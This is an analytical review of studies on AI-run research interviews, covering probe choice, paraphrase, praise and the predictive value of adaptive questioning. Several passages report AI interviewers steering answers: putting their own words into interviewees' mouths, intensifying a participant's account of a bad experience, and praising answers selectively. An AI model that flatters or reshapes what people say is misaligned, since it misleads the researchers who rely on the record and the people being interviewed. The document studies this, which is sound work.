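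Gårdhus and colleagues summarize a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned 40 university students to AInterviewer or a trained human interviewer. AInterviewer used OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and the interviews were about how students look for help with their studies. Answers to both kinds of interviewer were equally relevant, at 4.9 out of 5, and about equally specific, at 3.5 for the model and 3.8 for people. The pilot suggests that even a small model can keep a conversation on the subject, but these measures do not show which parts of an answer the model tended to pursue. The developers have since begun testing a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and report that it writes better follow-up questions.

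### SparkMe: probes chosen to raise a score

Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, treat interviewing as an optimization problem. Their system starts from a guide with topics and subtopics, and its measure of a good interview is

U = αC − βL + γE.

C is the sum of the scores for the subtopics in the guide, each scored from 0 to 1 by how fully the person has covered it. E is the same sum for "emergent" subtopics, which are relevant ones the person raises that are not in the guide. L is the burden of the questions on the person, and the researcher sets the weights α, β and γ.

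The weights determine when another question is worth asking. In their tests, Anugraha and colleagues used a guide on AI at work with 48 subtopics and set α = 1/48, β = 1/72 and γ = 1/24. The first ten questions were free, and each later one cost 1. A later question therefore raised the score only if it added more than

(1/72) / (1/48) = 2/3

of a planned subtopic, or a third of an emergent one. An unplanned theme was worth twice as much as a planned one. Once a subtopic was fully covered, more questions about it could only lower the score, unless they led to something new.

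Because a person's answers aren't known in advance, a planning agent simulates three possible continuations every two turns. Each contains three questions, and a model also writes the answers. The agent scores the continuations, here with equal weights on the three terms, and passes suggestions from the best one to the agent that talks to the person. Another agent keeps notes and marks subtopics as covered. It checks subtopics about events for a situation, a task, an action and a result, and subtopics about motivation or reasoning for enough detail.

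None of the formula's terms measures how much a subject matters to the person, which is an obvious gap for a study of values. The prompt for finding emergent subtopics tells the model to rank candidates by novelty, expected information and relevance to a topic in the guide, and to reject any that an existing subtopic could cover, even loosely. If the guide already has a subtopic on working hours, the worker's school run counts as a detail of it. If she mentions her children three times, the second and third mentions add nothing new, although a human interviewer might take the repetition as a sign that she cares most about them.

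That is partly because SparkMe's developers built and tested it to learn how people use AI at work. A researcher can change the weights, and Anugraha and colleagues mention that the formula could include terms for rapport, clarity or ethical constraints. Someone studying values could add a term for returning to what the interviewee has stressed. When the developers removed the planner's reward for emergent subtopics in their tests, interviews covered the guide faster but produced fewer new themes.

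An example in the paper shows how planning can introduce a phrase into an interview. The interviewee, a legal professional played by a language model, had described how an AI system's mistakes could prompt new ideas. The planner simulated a continuation in which she said that using AI was a way to "stress-test my own assumptions". The interviewer then asked the actual interviewee how she would design her use of AI if it were a kind of "stress test" for her reasoning, and she replied that she treated AI as a deliberate stress test for her own reasoning. A reader who saw only this reply would think the metaphor was hers. The published example begins partway through the interview, so she may have used the phrase earlier, and a human interviewee might have objected to it.

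People found SparkMe more responsive than MimiTalk, an older system in which one model asks the questions and another supervises. The researchers recruited 70 workers from seven professions and randomly assigned half to each system. Participants rated SparkMe higher for depth (4.06 against 3.09 out of 5) and for adapting to their answers (4.09 against 3.49). The two groups were equally comfortable.

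The claim that SparkMe finds more new themes is harder to judge. A model identified the themes afterwards, using nearly the same definition of "emergent" that guides SparkMe's planner. It found none in MimiTalk's transcripts, and MimiTalk's scores for emergent insights are all 1, apparently because there was nothing to rate. The peers who rated SparkMe's themes gave them 4.14 out of 5 for relevance, but only 3.34 for novelty compared with the rest of the topic.

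### What happened when researchers randomized the probes

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* provides the best evidence on kinds of probe because it assigned them to people at random. In July 2024, about 1,800 Americans named the country's most important problem and answered questions about the economy, their news sources and their occupation. Depending on their group, they got no probes, confirmation probes, or elaboration and relevance probes, with at most one probe per question. The survey used SmartProbe, a model built on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which was already old by then.

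In the confirmation group, the model assigned each answer to a category and asked the respondent whether the category was right. The researchers also had three people code a sample of 100 answers per question. The table shows how often the respondents and the coders each agreed with the category the model chose.

| Question | Respondents agreed | Coders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
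| Economy, good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for view of the economy | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Some of the gap may come from coders' mistakes, since coders have to guess what respondents meant. The researchers attribute it to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes. They point out that coders put between 10 and 40 percent of answers in "none of the above", while fewer than 5 percent of respondents ended up there. A yes from the warehouse worker to "So what you value is independence?" is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially if her reasons were hard to put into one category.

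Elaboration and relevance probes made answers about the most important problem and the economy more specific and better explained, but not more relevant or complete. The extra words were mostly the kind other respondents also used. Interviews lasted about six minutes instead of three, and people were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to drop out at the first question. Because the platform combined the two kinds of probe, the experiment cannot separate their effects, though most probes were requests to elaborate.

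The model followed up on 96 percent of answers about the most important problem and an even larger share of answers on the other subjects. The researchers suggest that it may have recognized what answers lacked, and for some questions the answers it probed were weaker than the few it did not. But it probed so often that its behavior was close to a fixed rule of always asking for more.

The same categories were generally common or rare whichever kind of probe people received, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.88 when the researchers compared the confirmation group with the others. This offers some reassurance that a single probe doesn't drastically change a survey's results. However, a category's share can move by several points while the correlation stays high, and a half-hour interview about what someone wants from life leaves much more room for steering than a single follow-up about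 inflation or jobs.

### How often the questions are leading or faulty

In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues instructed their model not to ask questions that guide or predetermine the answers, and not to offer associations, suggestions or ideas for how to reply. They compared the model, an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, with students who had heard a ten-minute talk on good interviewing. The model and the students used the same questionnaire about politics and democracy, and two assistants checked every turn against the guidelines.

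They counted an average of 72 violations per interview for the model and 64 for the students, but the mistakes differed. The students committed 75 percent of the violations that involved guiding people with associations or suggestions. With six student interviews and five by the model, that is about two and a half times as many per interview, if the percentage refers to the raw count. The model committed 88 percent of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer, and 67 percent of the cases of judging an answer, usually with praise. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from eleven interviews, and doing better than the students is a low standard because they also broke the rules often.

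Shen and colleagues compared an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with trained interviewers. Online raters judged the model's questions to be about as clear, relevant and informative as the interviewers' when it had only basic instructions. The researchers then listed 14 common mistakes, such as using jargon, asking vague questions and failing to clarify an unclear answer. A human analyst and GPT-4o each wrote questions meant to avoid a particular mistake. In 87 of 128 pairs, raters thought the model's question avoided the mistake better.

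The list of 14 mistakes does not include asking leading questions. An interviewer can even avoid some of the mistakes by adding material. One of these is failing to consider alternatives, which the analyst found in all 30 of the human questions tested. If the model asks the worker whether a different shift pattern would suit her just as well, it avoids that mistake but introduces a subject she had not raised. This is often useful in software design, where the interviewer wants to find needs that people forget to mention. The raters also judged the questions by reading them, so the study does not show how the questions affected anyone's answers.

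Anugraha and colleagues checked directly for leading questions by having a separate model rate whether the questions in their interviews with people introduced new content, presupposed something or evaluated the answer. Scores ran from 1 (strongly leading) through 2 (mildly leading) to 3 (clean). SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973, so at most about 4 percent of SparkMe's questions and 3 percent of MimiTalk's scored below 3. Two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's scored 1, including "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?"

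Human experts were less satisfied. Five people with PhDs and experience in qualitative or user research read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. They gave SparkMe 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20 for leaving people in control of their own answers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experts also wrote that MimiTalk's questions were generally shorter and more neutral, and that SparkMe's were sometimes wordy, had several parts or were "highly framed". They rated SparkMe clearly higher for probing (3.85 against 2.70) and for building on what people had said. One would expect this trade-off between probing and leaving people in control when questions are closely fitted to their answers.

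None of these studies shows that an instruction against leading questions works, because none compares the same model with and without it. The instruction may have little effect, since MimiTalk's prompts, as Anugraha and colleagues print them, contain no rule against leading questions, yet its questions got the better ratings. Chat models may ask fairly open questions by default. Another reason for caution is that the model in the study by Wuttke and colleagues followed up well on unclear answers in trial runs but mostly failed to do so in the real interviews. The researchers warn that small changes to a prompt can have such side effects, so a rule that worked in one version of an interview needs testing again in the next.

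The interviewing models named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may follow instructions better, which would help with how they word their questions, but choosing what to ask about is a separate problem.

### Steering without leading words

The interviewer could follow the worker's longer answer with "What is it like when they leave you alone?" or "What is it like on the early shift?" Neither question suggests an answer, and both use her own words. Questions built only from the person's own material get the highest marks on the scale that Anugraha and colleagues used. But the first question would probably lead to a transcript about autonomy, and the second to one about her family. Checking one question at a time cannot detect this, because it does not cover what the interviewer passed over.

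Even one probe can change the balance of a transcript considerably. In the experiment with SmartProbe, replies to elaboration and relevance probes were longer on average than the first answers. Suppose the worker's first answer gives equal space to being left alone, pay and the school run, and her reply to the probe is as long as that answer and stays on one subject. That subject's share of her words goes from a third to

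(1/3 + 1) / 2 = 2/3.

After a second probe on the same subject, 7/9 of what she has said is about being left alone. She has said nothing untrue, and she may well care about being left alone, but she never said that it mattered twice as much as her pay and her children put together. This does little harm if the researcher only records which subjects came up, since all three are in her first answer. It does more harm if someone later has to name her main value.

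Instructions that look harmless can also affect which remark the model follows up on. The prompt that Wuttke and colleagues developed, in the version that Anugraha and colleagues reprint, tells the model to avoid direct questions on intimate topics. That is considerate, but if a participant mentions both a supervisor and their children, the model may ask only about the supervisor. A study of what people value would then collect more about work and less about home, even if the model asked no leading questions.

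A researcher can look for such a preference before interviewing anyone by giving the model the same prepared answer a hundred times and counting how often it asks about each remark. Changing the order of the worker's remarks would show whether the model just asks about the last one. Gårdhus and colleagues built a pilot mode into AInterviewer that accepts prepared answers, so the test would take little extra work there.

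## Paraphrase and praise from the interviewer

Suppose the model tells the warehouse worker, "It sounds like autonomy is really important to you," and then asks how her supervisor treats her. She now has to respond to a claim about herself as well as a question, though the restatement may look like a courtesy or a check that the model has understood her.

### What a restatement does to an answer

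Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk turn by turn, call such restatements formulations. John Heritage and Rod Watson described them in 1979. *Reformulating and Mirroring in Psychotherapy* (Knol, Huiskes and colleagues, 2020) summarizes their work as showing that a formulation keeps some of what a person said, deletes other parts and transforms what is left. "Autonomy" keeps the worker's liking for being left alone, but it deletes "they" and any hint that somebody is bothering her, and it turns a remark about her working day into a principle.

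*Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy* (Antaki, Barnes and Leudar, 2005) explains that a formulation can give the gist of an answer or its upshot, which is something the answer seems to imply. In both cases the other person normally replies, and the conversation is set up for a yes. The other person can agree in one word but usually has to explain a disagreement. In one of Heritage and Watson's examples, an interviewee says that "we" have never hesitated to act where freedom is being abused. The interviewer concludes that there might be another occasion to use the law against unions. "Not necessarily against unions", the interviewee replies, and then needs several more lines to say what he or she meant.

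People often let a formulation pass. One of the therapy clients recorded by Antaki and colleagues said he wanted more freedom, to go sailing, go walking and meet people. His therapist told him that he was saying he wanted to fill his days with things he loved once he got his life sorted out. After half a second he quietly said yes, thereby agreeing that his life needed sorting out, which he had not said himself. Another client said he had fewer visions at his parents' house because there were more people to talk to and more to do. The therapist concluded that the visions came mostly when he was alone with nothing to do, and the client took 1.2 seconds to agree. Antaki and colleagues suggest that the pause may show reluctance, but the transcript of a typed interview would show the agreement without the pause.

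Therapists have good reasons to reshape what clients say when they paraphrase it, because they are trying to help clients see their troubles in a way that treatment can address. An interviewer who wants to record what people already value doesn't have those reasons, but the technique looks the same in both settings. Antaki and colleagues write that offering a paraphrase "masks the non-neutrality" of the therapist's description, since the therapist seems to be repeating the client's own words.

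The interviewer's new wording can also come to be treated as the interviewee's own, as "stress test" was in the example from SparkMe. In a session transcribed by Knol and colleagues, a patient said that she hit spiders with a slipper or chased them outside, while her mother just picked them up. After a ten-second silence the therapist said "tough lady". The patient chuckled, agreed that her mother was "a bit of a tough lady", and remarked that she was calling her own mother one, though the therapist had introduced the phrase only seconds earlier. The patient did tone the phrase down, so she was not merely repeating it, and it may well suit her mother.

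An interviewer can avoid new vocabulary by repeating a word the person has used. When another patient said she felt pity for the child she had once been, the therapist just said "pity". The interviewer still chooses which word to repeat, but the person gets to say what it means. Knol and colleagues collected 200 excerpts from the treatment of eight people with depression in which therapists gave back something the patient had said. The therapists reworded it in 147 excerpts and repeated it in 45. Rewording was more common even in psychodynamic therapy, which favors staying with the patient's own language, by 61 to 34. If trained therapists with a theoretical reason to repeat people's words mostly reword them, a model told only to interview well will probably do the same.

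### One interview, phrase by phrase

The software developer who wrote *anthropic research subject #80,508* saved a copy of his interview in Anthropic's December 2025 study and published it with comments about three months later. The table shows how the interviewer restated six ideas from his answers.

| Idea | What he wrote | What the interviewer wrote | What he did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help he wants | "Researching, organizing, planning, exploring and thinking" | "all that research, organizing, and planning" | Went on to what the help would let him do |
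| Conductor | He wants to be "the conductor of the symphony" | Used "conductor" six times | Used it again three months later |
| Control | "I always feel like I'm in control" | "really important to the collaboration", later "so central to your vision" | Did not repeat the word, but later named fear of losing control as a theme of the interview |
| Tension | Did not use the word | "that tension" between low-effort tools and being specific | Wrote three months later of "the core tension I described" |
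| Identity | Worried about "not providing value by being specific" | Asked what this would mean for his "work or identity" | Answered about time and value |
| A bad experience | "a pretty bad mental space for a few days" | "losing your sense of self" | Did not take it up |

In the first row, he asked for help with five things, and the interviewer left out exploring and thinking, the two that fit least well with the idea of AI clearing away chores. It then asked what he would do once AI was handling the rest. From then on, the interview presents him as someone who wants to hand over small tasks so that he can do the deep work himself. That may be a fair picture of him, but his original list doesn't fit it as neatly.

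The interviewer gradually gave control more weight than the interviewee had. He used the word once, to explain why Claude Code's planning mode, in which he had the model do research before it wrote any code, came close to what he wanted. The interviewer first said only that a sense of control seemed important to the collaboration working well for him. He next described adding a feature to his app, and then complained about tools that rewrite people's prompts. He didn't mention control in either answer, but the interviewer now called it central to his vision. Near the end, it thanked him for describing "the conductor who maintains control and quality throughout the process", though he had never connected the conductor with control.

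The interviewer may still have chosen the right word. The interviewee objected to models that seem to prefer what they want to "the prompt as given", and he asked why he would be in a conversation he was not driving. Most readers would say that both remarks are about control. But we can't tell from the transcript how important control was to him compared with, say, the quality of the finished work or his pleasure in making it. He talked about both of those too, and the interviewer gave neither the same prominence.

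The interviewer changed his account of the bad experience more. He wrote that he had been ill and stressed from work, that a chatbot had latched on to his insecurities, and that he was lost in a bad mental space until he started feeling better a few days later. The interviewer called this "genuinely disorienting and frightening", said that the chatbot had amplified his confusion, and spoke of him losing his sense of self. It added the fear, confusion and loss of self, although his word "lost" gave it some basis. It also left out that he felt better within a few days. Vehviläinen, in *A review of conversational practices in psychotherapy*, describes therapists similarly replacing a client's word with one that intensifies the emotion. They may do this to get the client to talk more openly about feelings.

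This interviewer asked how AI systems should be designed to avoid such harm, not how he felt, and he answered that question. To correct the description, he would have had to ignore the question and return to a sentence that was meant as sympathy. The interviewer then repeated the idea in its closing message, as "losing yourself in an unhealthy AI interaction". Anyone counting the participants who had lost their sense of self to a chatbot could easily include him, although he neither wrote nor confirmed that description.

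The same thing happens throughout the conversation, because the interviewer almost always puts the restatement and the next question in one message. In the therapy sessions, the client usually had a turn to accept or reject a formulation, but the developer did not. He never explicitly confirms or rejects a restatement, except perhaps with the "Yeah" before he compares himself to a conductor. His silence could mean that he agreed, didn't care, or was only looking for the question.

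But he was not easily led. When the interviewer asked about better design, he said the problem called for a change in culture more than in products. He did not respond to the suggestion that his identity was at stake. He did adopt some of the interviewer's language without any sign of reluctance. After it asked what would happen if AI systems started "doing what they want", he wrote, "If AI is going to do what it wants, then why am I here?" That phrase had begun as his own complaint about models, so he recognized it when the interviewer used it.

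Three months later he reread the transcript and was surprised by how little his thinking had changed. He still wanted to be the conductor, and he still thought people underestimated the mental health risks. This makes it unlikely that the interviewer talked him into a view he did not hold. It is weaker evidence that the restatements got his priorities right, because he was comparing his views with a transcript that contained the interviewer's phrases as well as his own. For example, his phrase "the core tension I described" uses the interviewer's word "tension", though he may have picked it up from Anthropic's report, which he had seen by then, or simply found it the natural word.

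### Praise and agreement

The interviewer also praised him explicitly for seven of the twelve answers he gave after agreeing to start, with phrases such as "a powerful image", "a really nuanced point" and "beautifully articulated". It gave milder approval to two more, such as "That makes a lot of sense."

Long before chatbots, psychologists worried that an interviewer's reactions could influence people's answers. B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards shape behavior, wrote that interviewers in several experiments had shaped what people said "by very slight reinforcements and punishments" (quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 19*, 2023). Rogers's non-directive therapy was an obvious place to look for the effect, because it ruled out approval and disapproval.

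In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax published an analysis of recordings from one long, successful therapy that Rogers conducted. Raters judged excerpts for how empathic, warm and directive Rogers was, and for nine features of the client's speech. Rogers's manner varied with five of the nine. For instance, he was warmer and more empathic when the client showed insight or spoke in a style like his own. Over the course of the therapy, four of those five features changed in the direction that his responses favored.

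Truax's study covers one client, and it does not prove that the warmth caused the change. Clients in successful therapy probably gain insight anyway, and a therapist may warm to them because they are improving. But raters could hear what Rogers preferred even though he had spent decades trying to accept everything equally, and that alone is a problem for interviewers. An interviewer that calls one answer "beautifully articulated" and gives another no praise is far less subtle than Rogers was.

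Praise can steer people when it follows only some of their answers, whereas praise after every answer may do little more than keep them talking. Three of the developer's twelve answers got neither praise nor approval. One was a brief reply to the opening question, and another was his remark about planning mode. The third was his argument that language isn't intelligence and that models like the one interviewing him are unlikely to lead to superintelligence. The interviewer responded by saying he had touched on "broader concerns" and went back to an earlier topic.

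The rest of the interview doesn't support the conclusion that the company's model became less warm when he doubted the company's technology. The interviewer called his story about a harmful chatbot "a profound insight", and the return to an earlier topic was scheduled at that point in the other published interviews too. The interviewer's compliments favored a certain style of answer. It praised answers for being thoughtful, nuanced and balanced, and it kept finding two sides in them, with "friction" between small tasks and deep work, a "fine line" between interpreting and overriding, and a "striking" contrast between his good and bad experiences.

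The interviewer's apparent preference for mixed views matters because Anthropic's main finding was that people's hopes for AI come with matching fears. If the interviewer treated other participants the same way, it praised them for describing AI as both good and bad. Someone who thought AI was only good or only bad would have received less praise. This is a guess from one conversation, and testing it would require comparing many.

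The interviewer also showed approval by agreeing. After the developer called for cultural change, it wrote, "you're right that there's a cultural shift needed". A respondent who reads this learns what the interviewer supposedly thinks, which careful interviewers try to conceal. The developer had already given his opinion, so the comment couldn't have produced it, but such a comment could affect what someone says next.

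An example from therapy shows how approval and rewording can work together. In *Formulation and Clients' Agency in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Yao, Dong and Ji (2022) studied sessions at a Chinese mental health center. A woman with symptoms of depression told her therapist that after doing some housework she was not that upset. He restated this as her being delighted, and she then described herself as much better. When she said she had realized she could deal with her low mood herself, he exclaimed "great" and called it an epiphany. Another client resisted his therapist's rewording. When the therapist inferred that things were better when he had company, he answered that they were "somewhat better". Yao and colleagues chose these extracts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them which reaction is more common.

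### How far one transcript goes

The model that Wuttke and colleagues tested also praised people's answers, and people seem to like being interviewed this way. Anthropic asked the 1,250 professionals in its test to rate the conversation from 1 to 7. About 97 percent gave it at least a 5 for how well it had captured their thoughts, almost 98 percent did so for satisfaction, and 99 percent would recommend the format. If the restatements had often been badly wrong, more people would presumably have complained. But a person who has just spent ten minutes hearing that their views are insightful is inclined to say that the interviewer understood them. The question also covered the whole conversation, so someone could sincerely give it a 6 without having noticed that "control" had become central to their vision. Respondents in the SmartProbe experiment similarly accepted nearly every category the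 model proposed, including many that human coders rejected.

The developer's transcript can show when the interviewer introduced a particular word, but not what he would have said if the interviewer had only asked questions, or whether other participants got the same treatment. He is also an unusual participant, because he builds technology, writes long and reflective answers, and found the conversation interesting enough to save. A tired or less confident person might have accepted more of the interviewer's rewording, or said less for it to work with.

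The public transcripts of the 1,250 professionals would allow a much broader check. For each value a person ends up with, a researcher could find out who first used the word for it, and whether the person adopted it, toned it down, rejected it or said nothing. The researcher could also check whether the interviewer compliments answers that criticize AI as often as answers that praise it. Even then, a person who adopted the interviewer's word might have been about to use it anyway. To test whether the interviewer influenced the person's wording, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an interviewer that paraphrases and praises or to one that asks the same main questions without commenting on the answers.

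## What adaptive interviews reveal that fixed questions miss

An interviewer that chooses its own follow-ups and restates people's answers can steer them, so adaptive probes should have benefits that justify this risk. Researchers claim that these probes get people to say more, bring up matters the researcher had not listed, and produce transcripts that better predict what people would choose. Evidence for one of these benefits does little to support the others. An interviewer could get the warehouse worker to talk for twenty minutes about being left alone without learning that the early shift lets her pick up her kids. It could learn both things and still be unable to predict whether she would take a promotion that meant working evenings.

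### How much people say

Chopra and Haaland (2023), in *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, had GPT-4 interview 395 Americans about why they did not invest in the stock market. The model followed a topic guide that set the number of probes for each topic. On average, respondents answered about 18 questions and wrote about 760 words. Over 95 percent answered every question, although their payment did not depend on it, and they spent as much time and wrote as much on late answers as on early ones.

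This shows that people will put up with a long typed interview, but not that they say more than they would have otherwise. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) tested whether they do in *Conversations at Scale*. They built an open-source platform on which one model runs the whole interview from a single prompt. They instructed the model to let respondents bring up the topics, to ask for concrete events and examples, to find out why people see things as they do, and never to suggest an answer, "not even a broad theme". In August 2024 they recruited 466 Americans, matched to the population on age, income, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation, and asked them what makes their lives meaningful. They randomly assigned people to answer in an interview with GPT-4o or in three text boxes. Interviewees wrote 460 words on average, compared with 190 in the text boxes.

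Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, found a similar difference in speech. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned homeowners to talk about windows and doors with an interviewer based on GPT-5.1 or to record answers to fixed open questions. Those who talked with the AI spoke 952 words on average, compared with 609 for those who answered fixed questions. A separate group of 24 people interviewed by human professionals averaged 1,404. Austin and colleagues (2026) also found that people gave more words and more reasons in AI interviews than in fixed surveys.

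The evidence that adaptive interviews produce longer answers is therefore strong, but the SmartProbe experiment showed that longer answers are not better in every respect. In a test by Cuevas and colleagues (2025) with 399 people, one version of the chatbot asked the same follow-ups regardless of what people said. According to Geiecke and Jaravel, respondents were more satisfied with the adaptive interviewer, but their answers were no richer on several measures.

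Geiecke and Jaravel got a more favorable result from experts. They gave two sociology PhD students 20 pairs, each with an interview and a text-box response about meaning in life. In 75 percent of the judgments, the students thought the interview gave a deeper understanding of the person, and they preferred the text box only once. However, the researchers had paired the longest interview with the longest text-box response, and so on down the ranking, so the interviews still had far more words. The students could probably also tell which was which, because only the interviews contained an interviewer's questions.

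Respondents saw a much smaller difference. On a scale from 1 to 4, interviewees rated how well their interview summarized what gave them a sense of meaning at 3.58 on average, and people in the other group rated their own text at 3.45. The difference is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but it is small given that the interviews produced more than twice as many words.

Other experts rated the interviewer's skill. Sociology PhD students gave 20 interviews on seven topics an average of 2.95 out of 5, where 3 stood for an average human expert working by text chat. In a later test on the same scale, eight students read transcripts without knowing who had conducted each interview. The AI interviewer averaged 3.9 when it spoke and 3.2 when it typed, while human interviewers averaged 3.6 face to face and 2.8 when they typed. Each of these four averages comes from only 15 to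 17 grades, and experts often disagreed about the same transcript. The grades also don't measure how much readers learn about respondents that fixed questions would have missed.

### What people bring up

One participant let Geiecke and Jaravel publish her whole interview. When asked what made her life meaningful, she wrote, "Having children makes it meaningful". The interviewer followed up with ten messages about her children, asking, among other things, what she taught them, how they reacted, and how her youngest coped with the death of a fish. It asked whether anything else gave her a sense of meaning only after those ten messages. She answered, "My job", and it turned out that she worked at a rehabilitation center and had helped a pregnant client through treatment.

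The follow-ups about her job drew out a moving story that she might well have left out of a text box. But she first raised the topic when asked whether there was anything else, a question a researcher could plan in advance to ask everyone. Following up on one topic also leaves less of the half hour for others, and a person with less patience for questions about her children might have left before reaching that question.

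Across the whole study, the interviews did not clearly improve coverage. After reading many transcripts, Geiecke and Jaravel listed twelve activities and twelve feelings that people associated with a meaningful life, then used a model to check each response for these items. The table shows some of the results.

| Major source of meaning, or feeling associated with it | Interviews | Text boxes |
|---|---|---|
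| Family | 72% | 67% |
| Work | 31% | 22% |
| Friends | 30% | 25% |
| Religion or spirituality | 17% | 18% |
| Pets | 17% | 13% |
| Volunteering | 6% | 13% |
| Belonging | 79% | 73% |
| Joy and happiness | 36% | 35% |
| Purpose | 34% | 49% |
| Contributing to something greater | 33% | 47% |

Interviewees mentioned an average of about 2.8 of the twelve activities, compared with about 2.6 for people in the text-box group. The text-box group mentioned slightly more of the listed feelings, averaging 3.5 compared with 3.3. The interviews produced more than twice as many words but about the same number of themes.

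These totals leave out themes that were not on the list, and they count only sources of meaning that the model judged "major", which may be a harder test to pass in a long transcript than in a short paragraph. The model also coded some themes poorly. In a check of 38 interviews, its decisions about volunteering had no positive correlation with those of two research assistants, so the difference in that row may not mean anything. But the totals are hard to reconcile with the idea that people had many more sources of meaning in mind and needed an interviewer to bring them out.

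Geiecke and Jaravel emphasize that interviewees mentioned pets as often as religion. A researcher writing a closed question might not have thought to include pets, which is a fair criticism of closed lists and repeats what Schuman and Presser found with the job question. But it is not evidence for adaptive probes, because 13 percent of people also mentioned pets when answering an open question in a text box.

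The differences for purpose and contributing to something greater are too large to be chance. One possible explanation is that the interviewer was instructed to gather specific details and avoid questions that lead only to broad generalizations. Someone alone with a text box may write that she wants to leave the world a better place. If an interviewer keeps asking her for a recent example, she will talk about the playground instead. Both accounts are true, but a researcher who compared only the published percentages might conclude that one group cared more about purpose, when the groups differed only in how researchers had questioned them.

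An interviewer's agenda can also introduce a theme. Shortly before the French legislative election of 2024, Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed 422 people about their votes. The most common reason was rejecting other parties, which 58 percent mentioned, compared with 30 percent for reducing inequality. But the prompt had instructed the interviewer to find out whether people were voting mainly for their own party's ideas or against those of the others. It also left out the general instructions against leading questions. The far right seemed close to a majority that week, so many voters surely did want to keep a party out of power. Still, the prompt gave the interviewer a reason to raise this motive with everyone, and no similar reason to raise other topics, such as crime.

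Deng and colleagues report that adaptive interviews covered more than fixed questions did, but they measured coverage in two ways that mean different things. One measure counted how many themes from the researchers' own interview plan each person discussed. When people described buying windows or doors, they covered 7.3 of 9 themes in adaptive interviews and 5.9 with fixed questions. The advantage remained in three of the four parts of the interview when the researchers compared answers of similar length. This result is useful to a company that needs complete answers, but it shows that the model got people to cover the researchers' list, which is very different from finding what the list left out.

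For their other measure, which did not depend on a list, they had a model extract every customer need from the transcripts, such as wanting lower energy bills, and merged similar ones automatically, which left 252. Groups of 24 adaptive interviews contained about 112 different needs on average, compared with 76 for groups of 24 fixed interviews. The 24 interviews by human professionals contained 109 but cost about five times as much, so the adaptive interviews found the most needs for the money.

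Much of this advantage over fixed questions comes from longer transcripts. Dividing the number of needs by the average word count gives about 4.9 needs per thousand words for the adaptive interviews and 5.2 for the fixed ones. The interviewer deserves some credit that the rate hardly fell, since new needs become rarer the longer a person talks. But the merging left near-duplicates. "Desire for a cost-effective solution for window replacement" and "Cost-efficient window and door replacements" count as two needs, and people have more chances to repeat a need in slightly different words when they talk for longer.

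Chopra and Haaland likewise argue that a single open question cannot show why people stay out of the stock market as fully as their interviews did. Respondents mentioned money, risk, a lack of information, the effort involved, distrust of markets and political objections, often in combination. The argument is plausible, since someone who first says that he cannot afford to invest may later admit that he also thinks the market is rigged. But they compare one question with about eighteen. To show that adaptive wording made the difference, they would have to compare their interviews with the same number of questions written in advance.

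The argument that interviews cover more is therefore strongest when they are compared with a closed list or one quick question, and much weaker when they are compared with a set of good open questions with room to answer. Interviews may still be a good way to write the closed list. In a later study of what Americans thought of the Trump administration's policies, Geiecke and Jaravel used interviews to collect people's explanations of how the policies would work, then tested those explanations in a closed survey of other people.

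### What people would choose

To test predictive accuracy, researchers give a model the interview transcript, have it answer new questions as the interviewee would, and compare its answers with the person's own. Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas did this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (released in 2023 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025). A model interviewed people about which articles they would like to read, which e-mail addresses a form should accept, and what they considered morally acceptable. It asked open questions, yes-or-no questions, or made up difficult cases for them to judge. For comparison, other people wrote their own instructions or labeled examples. The researchers measured how much more probability a model gave to a person's own answers to new cases after it had read the exchange.

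People's answers to the model's questions were often more informative than what they wrote unprompted. But the result was weak for moral judgments, the closest of the three areas tested to values. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) describes the moral result as no significant gain.

Their own study focused on choices between competing values. Forty-six adults each completed a typed interview of about an hour with a DeepSeek model. The model asked ten open questions about different areas of psychology, then three to five adaptive questions that quoted their own words and followed up on anything unclear, inconsistent, emotional or characteristic. Afterwards, everyone responded to 25 dilemmas that had no correct answers. The researchers had adapted these from well-known experiments, such as sacrificing one person to save several or dividing money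 with a stranger, and set them in everyday life.

Twenty-six of the participants also answered four fixed probes, such as one about a compromise they had been forced to make. GPT-5 then predicted each person's choices from different parts of the transcript. In the table, an accuracy of 1 means every prediction was right.

| Basis of the prediction | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer most other participants gave | 46 | 0.407 |
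| No information about the person | 46 | 0.392 |
| Ten main questions | 46 | 0.395 |
| Main questions and adaptive probes | 46 | 0.400 |
| The interviewer's summary | 46 | 0.388 |
| Main questions and adaptive probes | 26 | 0.402 |
| Main questions and fixed probes | 26 | 0.394 |

GPT-5 predicted people's answers about as well with no information about them as it did from an hour-long interview. Guessing the most popular answer was at least as accurate as predicting from any part of the interview. Predictions based on the adaptive probes were more accurate than those based on the fixed ones by less than one percentage point, or about one extra correct prediction for every five or six people. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 points in favor of the fixed probes to 4 points in favor of the adaptive ones, so the study rules out a large benefit from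 adaptive probes but not a small one.

Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine why GPT-5 made 453 wrong predictions on the 17 single-choice dilemmas. In 85 percent of them, it found no evidence in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the other options. In the remaining 15 percent, GPT-5 had overlooked the evidence, failed to put scattered pieces together, or drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

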